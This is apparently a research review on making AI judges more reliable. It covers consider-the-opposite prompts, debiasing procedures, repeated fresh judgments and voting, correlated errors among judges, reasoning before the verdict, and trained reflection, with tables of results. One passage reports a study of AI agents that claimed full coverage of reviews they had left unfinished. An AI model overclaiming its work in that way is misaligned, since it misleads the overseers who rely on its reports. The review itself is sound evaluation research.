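- **Fresh judgment:** the judge scores both replies again without seeing its first verdict.
- **Supporting case:** the judge writes an equally long case for the reply it chose, then scores both.
- **Opposing case:** the judge writes a case for the other reply, then scores both.
- **Opposing case after a coin toss:** the same, but the prompt says that chance decided the side.

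The supporting case controls for the extra length and effort. If both kinds of argument correct the same share of errors, the benefit came from another careful reading, and considering the opposite added nothing. But explaining an answer tends to strengthen belief in it, so the opposing case could look helpful only because the supporting case made judgments worse. The fresh judgments provide a baseline for detecting this, as the students who explained nothing did in Hirt and Markman's work.

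There are better arguments against wrong verdicts than against right ones, so if the judge is responding to the arguments, the opposing case should overturn wrong verdicts much more often. A judge that responds to perceived criticism instead would overturn right and wrong verdicts at similar rates, and would overturn fewer of them after the coin toss.

Developers should keep the cases the same length but vary the number of arguments, for example by using two and ten. They should also include comparisons that people find easy, since a prompt that improves borderline verdicts may cause most of its errors on clear ones.

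### What happens when models follow human debiasing methods

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest attempt to turn psychological interventions into procedures for models. It adapts five methods for reducing prejudice in people, each written as three steps. The closest to considering the opposite is counter-stereotypical imaging, whose steps are to recognize a stereotype, imagine someone who defies it, and add concrete details about that person. The other four methods are replacing the stereotype with a fairer reading, focusing on the individual, taking the individual's perspective, and recalling a positive encounter with someone from the group.

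Raj and colleagues applied these procedures in three ways. They put a worked example in the prompt, trained the model on such examples, or let it answer freely and then apply the steps to its own answer. The third is a form of guided reflection. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B on five sets of questions that measure social bias, and compared the results with those of eleven earlier methods.

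Guided self-revision, alone or after training, took the top two average ranks on every model. Training alone helped less, and less consistently. The procedures also reduced kinds of bias they hadn't covered, by up to 14.8 percentage points, and performance on separate reasoning tests mostly did not decline.

This is good evidence that a structured second pass can reduce stereotyped answers, but weaker evidence about verdicts. The measure of success was distance from an unbiased score. On two of the five question sets, that score is 50%, meaning the model prefers the stereotyped sentence half the time, so a model that chose at random would get a perfect result. These ranks and distances don't show how many good answers the revision spoiled, so a test on judges needs the correction and harm rates.

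Raj and colleagues also compared the five procedures on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they performed about equally well. They attribute the improvement to the psychological framing as a whole, but any second pass that mentions stereotypes and prescribes some steps might work. A control with equally long steps that aren't based on psychology could test which explanation is right.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared methods roughly like the two instructions in the capital punishment experiment. One method warned the model about a type of bias, which gave it a goal. Another had it recheck its answer for bias and answer again, which gave it at least a rough procedure. The figures below are averages across seven models, most of them small.

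| Share of answers counted as unbiased | Multiple-choice questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.7% | 71.4% |
| Warning | 62.8% | 92.3% |
| Second pass to recheck | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.5% | 96.5% |

The second pass helped much more than the warning on multiple-choice questions, as the experiment with people would suggest, but the warning helped slightly more in conversations. So a plain warning can be enough for a model, at least when the bias is as familiar as a gender or age stereotype.

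The scoring could also hide overcorrection. In one question, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model is asked who is productive. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but the benchmark also counts "the person who uses a wheelchair" as unbiased. A model that swapped one unsupported answer for its opposite would therefore appear to have improved. A one-sided instruction to consider the opposite might encourage this mistake.

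In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave older models questions with a right answer. They added misleading statements to the prompts, such as a claim that most people preferred the wrong option, and tested several remedies. In one task, the models had to decide whether statements from US central bank meetings favoured tighter or looser policy. The table averages their accuracy over three kinds of misleading statement and a combination of all three.

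| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 49.4% | 61.5% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Self-generated feedback | 44.8% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 61.7% |
| Debate between several copies | 45.5% | 61.0% | 83.4% | 49.8% |
| Warning | 54.9% | 72.0% | 86.6% | 70.4% |
| Finding and rewriting biased sentences | 85.3% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 84.3% |

Of the four models, only GPT-4o improved with feedback on its own answers, and the feedback lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by nine points. Debate, which also exposes a model to opposing arguments, helped none of them. It left Llama 3.1 8B at about 50%, which is chance level with two options. The debaters had all read the same misleading prompt, so they may have had little real disagreement.

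The most effective remedy was Lyu and colleagues' method, in which the model looks for biased sentences in the prompt and rewrites them before answering. This removes the misleading influence, while the other methods try to outweigh it. It worked well partly because the misleading sentences were separate from the evidence. A judge's own first verdict is also easy to separate from the case, but a misreading of the rubric can't be deleted in the same way because it isn't a sentence in the prompt.

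None of these three studies had a judge argue against its own verdict. Wu's test of choice blindness comes closest, because it had models praise the response they had rejected. But Wu also told the models that they had preferred that response, so the test measured whether they would correct a false record more than whether the arguments would persuade them.

### Whether the human explanation applies to models

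The backfire that Sanna and colleagues found depends on a feeling of difficulty, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. A judge can write ten reasons about as easily as two, so it has no similar cue that the last eight were hard to find, and it may give weak reasons as much weight as strong ones. A long list could still harm its verdict through padded or invented reasons, but in the opposite direction. People who struggled to find alternatives became more attached to the known outcome, whereas a judge that wrote ten plausible-sounding reasons for B might wrongly switch to B.

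Mussweiler and colleagues' explanation for the benefit applies more easily to models. In their theory of selective accessibility, listing counterarguments brings back to mind knowledge that the anchor had crowded out. A model relies on the text in its prompt, and a written counterargument becomes part of that text. This similarity in outcome doesn't show that people and models go through a similar process.

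One result from Raj and colleagues is a reason for caution about parallels between people and models. Recalling a positive encounter with someone from a stereotyped group was among the most effective procedures on Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure is plausible for people because they can remember real encounters, but that can't explain why it worked on a model that has never met anyone.

Hirt and Markman's study suggests a way to test their explanation on AI judges. Baseball fans in the study raised their opinion of the Phillies after explaining a win by another rival. An experimenter could have a judge rank five answers, argue for the second-placed one, and rank all five again. If the judge also changed how it ranked the third and fourth answers, the argument would have prompted a broader reassessment. If only the second answer rose, the judge may just have been responding to the extra praise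 it had written.

The biggest doubt about considering the opposite is whether models make the mistake it corrects. People in the capital punishment experiments gave too little weight to evidence against their views. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested were overconfident in answers they could see, but they also gave opposing advice far too much weight. An opposing case helps a judge that holds too firmly to its first verdict, but it would make the problem worse for a judge that changes its verdict whenever it meets disagreement. For that second kind of judge, it is safer to ask for the best case for each answer, in random order.

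## Alternatives to reflection: fresh judgments, reasons before the verdict, and training

Instead of asking a judge to reflect on its verdict, a developer can have it assess the case again without seeing that verdict, have it write out its reasons before giving any verdict, or train it to judge better. These options use the same computing budget as reflection, so it isn't enough for reflection to improve on a single verdict.

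### Judging the case again

A fresh re-judgment works like this:

1. The developer starts a new conversation with the case, the rubric and the scale, but without the earlier verdict, its reasons or any hint that this is a review.
2. The judge gives a verdict as if for the first time. The temperature should be above zero so that the runs can differ, and if the judge is comparing two answers, the developer swaps their order in half of the runs.
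3. After several runs, the developer averages the scores or takes the most common label.

In the chatbot case, a judge that first gave a 2 might give a 3 and a 4 in two fresh runs, so the average of all three scores is 3. The 2 counts toward the average but hasn't influenced the other scores.

Replacing the first verdict with one fresh verdict gains nothing on average, because a rerun breaks as many verdicts as it repairs. The benefit comes from combining them. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every case, and its errors are independent from run to run. The chance that at least two of three runs are right is

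0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five runs the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine, 90%.

Now suppose the judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the cases and 10% of the time on the rest, where it misreads the rubric. A majority vote over three judgments is right 97.2% of the time on the first group and 2.8% on the second, or 73.6% overall. Adding more votes can't raise the overall accuracy above 75%, because it makes the judge wrong more often on the second group.

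Voting also can't help much if a judge's verdicts rarely vary, and judges differ widely in how often theirs do. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged at temperature 0. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. On a set of chat questions in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

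In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was much steadier. It judged 774 reports by AI agents that had left a review unfinished, deciding whether each report disclosed the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. All eight runs agreed on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Taking the majority verdict would therefore change only about 2% of single verdicts, and those changes could be right or wrong.

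The two small OpenAI judges that Yagubyan tested needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes, and 15 on the least stable questions. But a stable majority can still be wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) used agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. For most models, this measure was most accurate at about ten runs, and with more runs the models tended to become overconfident.

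### Votes that share their mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a vote. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. In the invented example, φ between runs is 0.57, so three runs are worth 1.4 independent votes. The limit, however many runs there are, is 1/φ, or 1.75.

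Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Because the judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), their nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

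Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on a task much closer to judging, comparing two answers to a prompt. Kohli also used the human labels to simulate panels of ten people, which were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), another panel, made up of ten open-weight judges, provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These panels combined different models. Repeated runs of one model probably share even more of their errors because they have the same training.

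### Two guesses from one person

Vul and Pashler's 2008 experiment is the human version of a fresh re-judgment. They asked people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later surprised them by asking for a second, different guess. One group gave it immediately and another three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the original results:

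| Average squared error | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guess immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Second guess after three weeks (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging the two guesses gave an error 8% lower than that of the first guess alone in the first group and 18% lower in the second, even though the second guesses were worse than the first. Under the formula for averaging two estimates, these figures imply that the errors of the two guesses had a correlation of about 0.7 when the second guess was immediate and 0.55 when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, and averaging helped again in both conditions.

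Averaging can also improve decisions that are closer to a verdict. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, 113 people made the same face-matching decisions three times, and combining each person's answers improved their performance. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports that people who analysed whether their first guess was too high or too low made worse second guesses than people who simply guessed again.

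Deleting an AI judge's first verdict doesn't give it the full benefit a person gets from a three-week delay. Over three weeks, different facts may come to a person's mind. A model rereads the case with the same knowledge, so it may well notice and miss the same things.

### Reflection against more attempts at the same cost

The extra computation used for reflection could instead go toward more attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the two uses on 150 school and 150 competition mathematics problems, with versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The experiment counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a majority vote among independent attempts using the same total number of tokens.

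The 36 comparisons with voting covered seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest. No method was reliably better than voting. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model reviewed its own work or chose among its own answers. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

The results for Self-Refine, with three rounds of revision, show where the loss came from:

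| Model and problems | One attempt | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, school | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, school | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt while generating about five or six times as many tokens. The review did little direct harm overall, but using those tokens for voting instead would have raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

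Mirzaei also tested judging separately. The model wrote eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common one. The most common answer beat the model's choice by 5.3 to 17.3 points on the two smaller models. On the 7B model, the advantage was only 1.3 to 2.0 points, which could be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model chose the most common answer more often. When its choice differed from the most common answer and only one was right, the 7B model was right 20% of the time on school problems and 33% on competition problems, though there were few such cases.

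A reflection step can also have no effect without anyone noticing. In Reflexion, the model tries again only if it decides that its answer was wrong. The 1.5B model approved its first answer to all 300 problems, so it never retried. Reflexion scored well for the compute it used because it was in effect a single attempt. When Mirzaei forced three retries, Reflexion fell below the voting baseline. Developers should therefore log how often a judge's optional review runs.

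The models in this experiment are far smaller than current judges, and 150 problems are too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about five or six points. A length limit also cut off some long solutions, which hurts a method that gives one final answer more than it hurts voting. On the competition problems that every method finished, the 7B model's loss from Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. On those same problems, having the model choose among eight solutions became significantly better than voting with the same compute.

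Mirzaei points out that majority voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or summaries. Judges can use it even when they evaluate an essay, because their verdicts are labels or scores. The compute required may differ for judges, however, because they often read a long transcript and write a short verdict, while Mirzaei's main comparison counted only the tokens a model wrote.

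### Reasons before the verdict

More votes can't fix a mistake that a judge makes every time, but a different way of judging might. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared small Qwen 3 judges with their thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, the judge reasons at length before it picks the better of two answers. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge:

| | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
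|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| No thinking, several runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| No thinking, detailed rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | about 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | about 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, while combining several runs raised it by only 0.9 and took more computation. A small gain from combining runs is expected when a judge repeats its errors. Thinking also made the judge more consistent when the prompt contained a cue, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. However, a detailed rubric worked better than thinking on safety, and the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on difficult chat or safety even with thinking on.

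The study doesn't isolate the effect of the order of reasons and verdict, because turning on thinking also adds a lot of text and uses an ability the model learned in training. A clean test would have the same judge write equally long reasons before the verdict in one condition and after it in the other. The argument for putting reasons first is still strong, because reasons written after a verdict can't improve it.

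However, short reasons can make a judge's scores worse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared two ways of turning the probabilities that four judges assigned to each score from 1 to 9 into a verdict. One took the most likely score, and the other took the average weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually works better than using a single score.

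Having judges write a brief explanation before the score narrowed this distribution. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the typical spread fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. In tests where judges gave scores and Wang and colleagues used the weighted average, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Leaving it out raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when the model scored answers one at a time.

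Suppose the judge in the chatbot case initially gives a 40% probability to a 2, 20% to a 3 and 40% to a 4. If it begins by writing that the chatbot gave usable instructions, almost all of the probability may move to the 2. If it begins with the ignored request, the probability may move to the 4. The score is still as uncertain as before because it depends on which reason the judge happens to write first, but a single run doesn't show this. Several runs with different reasons could show it, but would take more compute.

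These findings conflict with the thinking study less than they seem to. The explanations were brief, the judges weren't reasoning models, and the harm appeared mainly when the judges gave scores. Explaining first usually helped smaller judges pick the better of two answers, which was also the task in the thinking study. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with an explanation and 68.6% without one.

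Asking a judge to reason first doesn't guarantee that its verdict is still open, because a model may already lean towards an answer before it starts reasoning, as Cox and colleagues found. Having the judge finalize its evidence notes before it scores doesn't solve this, since the leaning can affect which evidence it notes. Reasoning can also make different judges more likely to share errors. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

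### A judge that answers the question first

A judge can also commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the judge first answers the question. A second prompt then gives it that answer as a reference for marking another model's answer correct or incorrect. The study covered 11 judges and 21 tasks.

Under ordinary step-by-step judging, the judges overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. Whether a judge could answer a question was also only weakly related to whether it graded someone else's answer accurately. Writing its own answer before seeing the one under review gives the judge something to compare with that the other answer could not have influenced.

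On MMLU Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the method beat ordinary judging once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly itself. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between tasks. They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two don't match.

The judge's own answer therefore probably acts as a new anchor. The method raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly by about 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can choose judges by how well they answer questions. But the correlation would also rise if judges followed their own answers, right or wrong. The prompt may add to the effect by calling the judge's answer a "reference answer", which suggests more authority than a first attempt deserves.

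The judge's own answer is a useful anchor if it is usually right, so the method suits questions that the judge can reliably answer. It is riskier for open-ended work. A judge that wrote its own reply to the chatbot's customer might mark down a good reply that took a different approach. To measure the anchor's influence, an experimenter could replace the judge's answer with a wrong one and count how many correct answers the judge then rejects.

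### Training a judge to compare its own analyses

Training might make reflection itself more useful. SCoRe, an early example published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts at mathematics and programming problems. It added a bonus when the second attempt improved on the first, because a model rewarded only for correct answers can learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

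ReflectRM, by Qin and colleagues, applies training to judges. They built its training data in four steps:

1. An untrained judge compares two answers to the same request eight times, writing an analysis and a verdict each time.
2. Comparisons that it gets right all eight times are too easy, so they drop out. About 13,700 of the rest become ordinary training examples, in which the judge has to pick the answer that people preferred.
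3. Where the eight verdicts were mixed, Qin and colleagues pair an analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict. They label the first as better, which gives about 3,400 further examples.
4. The judge trains on both kinds of example together, in a ratio of four to one.

After training, the judge writes eight analyses of each new case. It selects the one it is most confident in, based on the probabilities of each analysis's least likely words, and compares the other seven with it. The analyses that win these comparisons vote on the verdict, and the selected analysis votes only if there is a tie or no winner.

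| Average accuracy on four tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.7% | 75.1% |
| Trained on answers only, one verdict | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Trained on answers and analyses, one verdict | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| The same, with reflection | 76.4% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement came from better first verdicts. The smaller judge gained 3.7 points in total, 2.5 of which it gained even when giving a single verdict without reflection. The larger judge gained 1.5 of its 2.2 points the same way. Kang and colleagues found the same in mathematics, where training on reflective examples mainly improved first answers.

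Some of the remaining gain comes from voting. On two of the tests, the smaller judge averaged 80.3% with one verdict, 80.9% with a vote among randomly chosen analyses, and 81.9% with a vote among the winning analyses. Choosing analyses by reflection therefore added about one point over choosing them at random.

Qin and colleagues also compared ReflectRM with a majority vote of 15 ordinary judgments, which takes the same number of model calls. ReflectRM scored 76.4% on the four tests and the vote scored 73.6%. The voting judge seems to be the one trained only on answers, because its scores are almost identical to the scores for that judge's single verdicts. If so, the gap combines the effects of training and reflection, and 15 votes were hardly better than one, which is another sign that the judge repeats its errors.

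Ordinary reflection did worse. In a variant that Qin and colleagues call "Review & Revise", the judge criticized and updated its first verdict, and it averaged 78.0% on the two tests. If this was the same trained judge, reviewing its first verdict lowered its average by 2.3 points. This is a rare result on judges reviewing their own verdicts, but it doesn't show how many verdicts the review corrected and how many it made wrong.

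It's less clear that ReflectRM learned to recognize good reasoning. The training labels depend only on whether an analysis led to the right verdict, so a poor analysis that happened to reach the right verdict counts as better than a careful one that didn't. Qin and colleagues argue that comparing two analyses reduces the risk of rewarding rationalizations. But the judge could also succeed by predicting which answer people preferred and choosing the analysis that agrees.

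Their own example can be read this way. A user asked a chatbot to keep its replies short. One reply just agreed, while the other agreed and asked how it could help. One analysis favoured the first reply and called the extra question unnecessary, while another favoured the second reply because it was engaging. ReflectRM preferred the second analysis, which matched the human label. But neither analysis contains an obvious error, so choosing between them is mostly choosing between the two replies. A stricter test would pair two analyses that reach the same correct verdict, one of which gives an invented reason, and check whether the judge picks the other.
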